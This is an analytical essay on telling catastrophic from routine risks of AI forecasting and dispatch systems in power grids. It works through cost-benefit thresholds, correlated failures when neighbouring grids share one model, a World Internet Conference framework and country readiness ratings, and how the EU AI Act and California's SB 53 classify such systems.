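An assessor can treat a catastrophic risk as routine or a routine risk as catastrophic. The same region shows what each mistake would cost.

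Suppose the older program makes large errors on 2% of winter days, twice as often as the AI. If a regulator banned the AI while the neighbours used other models, shortages would double, from one every 56 winters to one every 28. If the regulator instead allowed unrestricted use after the neighbours had bought the same model, shortages would rise to about one every two winters. Five grids with different, less accurate programs would therefore run short far less often than five grids that share the more accurate AI.

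The general rule is that extra precautions are worth their cost when

chance of catastrophe > cost of precautions ÷ (loss × share of catastrophes prevented)

If precautions cost $20 million a winter and prevent half of all blackouts, and a blackout costs society $10 billion including the value it places on lives, the precautions are worth paying for when the chance of a blackout without them is above 0.4% a winter. That chance is about 0.04% when the neighbours use other models and 1.1% when they use the same one. An assessor who doesn't know whether the neighbours use the same model should ask them, which would cost less than the precautions. If the assessor can't find out, the precautions are worth paying for when the chance of a shared model is above about 35%.

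The cost of too much caution appears in the budget every year, and a regulator can usually relax the rules later. Too little caution may go unnoticed for a long time. If a blackout happens once in 93 winters, there is a 90% chance of getting through ten winters without one, and each quiet winter makes the precautions look less necessary. Too much caution can also last longer than it should, because a utility that refuses to run the AI gathers no evidence about it, a problem the utility can avoid by running the AI as an adviser.

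Calling too many risks catastrophic also takes attention from the ones that are. Ten inspectors who each need three months for a thorough examination can do 40 a year. That is enough to examine 40 dangerous systems every year, but if the regulator puts 400 systems in the same category, each is examined only once in ten years.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game the thresholds and definitions in a classification scheme to reduce their obligations. A regulator should therefore ask for the evidence behind a "routine" verdict.

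### Sorting risks by urgency and consequences

The World Internet Conference uses two questions instead of three tests. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how widely the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether people can reverse it. Together these give four kinds of response:

| | Limited, correctable consequences | Widespread or lasting consequences |
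|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Rapid response to stop the spread | Safeguards before deployment, and means to intervene afterwards |
| **Less urgent** | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |

This scheme keeps the two answers separate, so a severe but slow risk isn't rated as medium. It also sorts situations rather than technologies. For example, the dispatch AI might require a rapid response while only one region uses it, and safeguards before deployment once five regions share it.

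The World Internet Conference counts reversibility as part of the consequences, and the time to intervene resembles manageability. It does not assess foreseeability separately, which matters most for new risks. Urgency depends partly on harm that has already happened, so an assessor could easily give a low rating to a failure that has never occurred. There are no numerical thresholds, so two assessors could classify the same system differently.

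Another weakness of the long-term monitoring box is that monitoring works only if someone can still act on the results. If a utility loses its manual forecasters one by one, counting them each year won't stop the decline.

The World Internet Conference also examined how well 24 countries are prepared for risks from advanced AI. It rated each on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Countries were better at making rules than at preparing for failures. In institutions and organisation, 51% of the ratings showed relatively stable arrangements, compared with 27% in accountability and the governance of the wider AI ecosystem. Some of the individual indicators matter directly to infrastructure:

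| Arrangement | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 of 24 |
| Monitoring for signs of risk | 16 of 24 |
| Cross-border warnings, shared cases and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Registering AI systems, auditing them and detecting anomalies | 6 of 24 |
| Limiting risks, permissions and deployment | 5 of 24 |

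Around 40% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for emergency response, recovery and learning from incidents. Many of the countries might therefore notice a problem but not be well prepared to contain it.

The share of countries with stable arrangements for cross-border warnings, seven of 24, overstates coverage because a warning needs both a sender and a receiver. Those seven countries form 21 of the 276 possible pairs, so only about one pair in 13 has stable arrangements at both ends. If the five grids in the example were in different countries, their operators might each learn about the model's flaw separately.

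These ratings are a rough guide. They depend on what countries publish, and a written emergency plan may never have been tested. The sample has 13 high-income countries but only three from the two lowest income groups, and the World Internet Conference warns against applying the findings to other countries. Companies that sell AI, including Baidu and Tencent, are among the contributors.

### How the law uses the same criteria

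The EU's AI Act has separate categories for systemic risk and critical infrastructure. Systemic risk concerns general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues summarise its definition as focusing on high-impact capabilities, effects across the market and spread along the value chain. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Critical infrastructure comes under "high-risk" AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that this category depends mainly on how people use a system.

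The dispatch AI could black out five regions without posing a systemic risk in the Act's sense, because it is a specialised forecasting system and not a general-purpose model. The model behind a popular chatbot could pose such a risk even if no power company used it.

The two sets of rules also apply from different dates. The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Those for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Operators of systems already in service by December 2027 will generally have to comply only if the design changes significantly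 after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Some grid AI will never be in the high-risk category, which covers only "safety components". Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers people or property. An explanatory recital excludes systems that serve only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience, and lets the provider determine the system's purpose.

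The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, treats demand forecasting for a grid as not high-risk because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes AI that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in such a system could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but sees no direct link between the system and the harm. AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns is high-risk.

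The forecasting part of the dispatch AI is therefore probably outside the high-risk category. The part that controls power stations is harder to classify, because its failure could endanger people but its supplier might describe its purpose as making electricity cheaper. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

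Looking for a direct link between an AI system and harm is a poor way to find systemic risk, because most of the harm in a cascade comes indirectly, through other companies' equipment. For example, a forecast that is harmless while reserves are ample can cause a blackout when five grids need the same reserves.

Article 7 of the Act makes reversibility one of the criteria for changing the list of high-risk uses. This criterion helps decide how strictly to regulate a use of AI, and does not separate systemic risks from catastrophic ones. The Act also counts a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident. On a strict reading, none of the five large failures since 2024 would have met that description, even if AI had caused them, because every service came back. The Iberian blackout could still have qualified as a serious incident because people died.

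The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, lists difficulty of reversal, cascading effects and speed that may outpace countermeasures among the features of systemic risk. A risk that fails the tests of reversibility and manageability is therefore a more typical systemic risk under the Code, whereas in the argument, failing them marks a risk as catastrophic.

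California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, conflicts with the argument on foreseeability. It applies to developers of the most advanced models and defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve specific conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the developer's control. An AI agent that attacked a grid could meet this definition, but a bad load forecast would not, regardless of how many deaths it caused.

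"Foreseeable" has a practical purpose in a law like SB 53, because a company can't reasonably plan for something nobody could have anticipated. A harm is usually foreseeable if someone could have expected its general type, even without knowing its path, size or timing. SB 53 is therefore weak evidence that people can predict catastrophes, but it does mean that the definition of catastrophic risk can't include "unforeseeable", at least in California.

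| Text | Category | Criterion | Fit with the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Systemic risk | Capability and reach | Uses none of the three tests |
| AI Act, Article 7 | High-risk uses | Reversibility, among others | A matter of degree, not of kind |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk | Hard to reverse, fast, cascading | Opposes it |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Foreseeable | Opposes it |
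| World Internet Conference | Catastrophic risk | Hard to reverse | Supports it |

The legal category determines which obligations a utility has. It can't replace the three tests, because a system outside all of these categories could still black out a region.

### When to assess again

The World Internet Conference recommends a fresh look when use expands substantially, when a system enters a high-impact setting, or when similar incidents start to accumulate. Better safeguards can also justify moving a risk back to routine management. The utility in the example could turn this advice into a list of specific events:

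| Event | What it could invalidate | Who would know first |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour adopts the same model | Imports and help with a restart | The neighbour and the supplier |
| The supplier changes the model or its data | The test on 20 past winters | The supplier |
| The AI gains control of more equipment | The limits on what an error can do | The utility |
| The older program or its trained staff go | The fallback | The utility |
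| A drill takes longer than 45 minutes | The manageability verdict | The utility |
| Another operator has a near miss | The estimated error rate | The other operator |

Each new assessment should compare the AI's risk with the original limit, not with the risk of the previous version. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps shifting, risk can build up undetected. In the original case, where the neighbours use other models, no single update would look important if each made a blackout 10% more likely. But after eleven updates, which would take less than three years at one every 90 days, a blackout would happen more than once in 1,000 winters.

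The law may not prompt a utility to reassess its AI system when reassessment is most needed, which is when a neighbouring utility buys the same model. For a system already in service, the EU's high-risk rules generally begin to apply when its design changes significantly, and a neighbour's purchase doesn't change the design. The supplier knows which grids use its model, so the utility's contract should require the supplier to disclose when a neighbour buys it.
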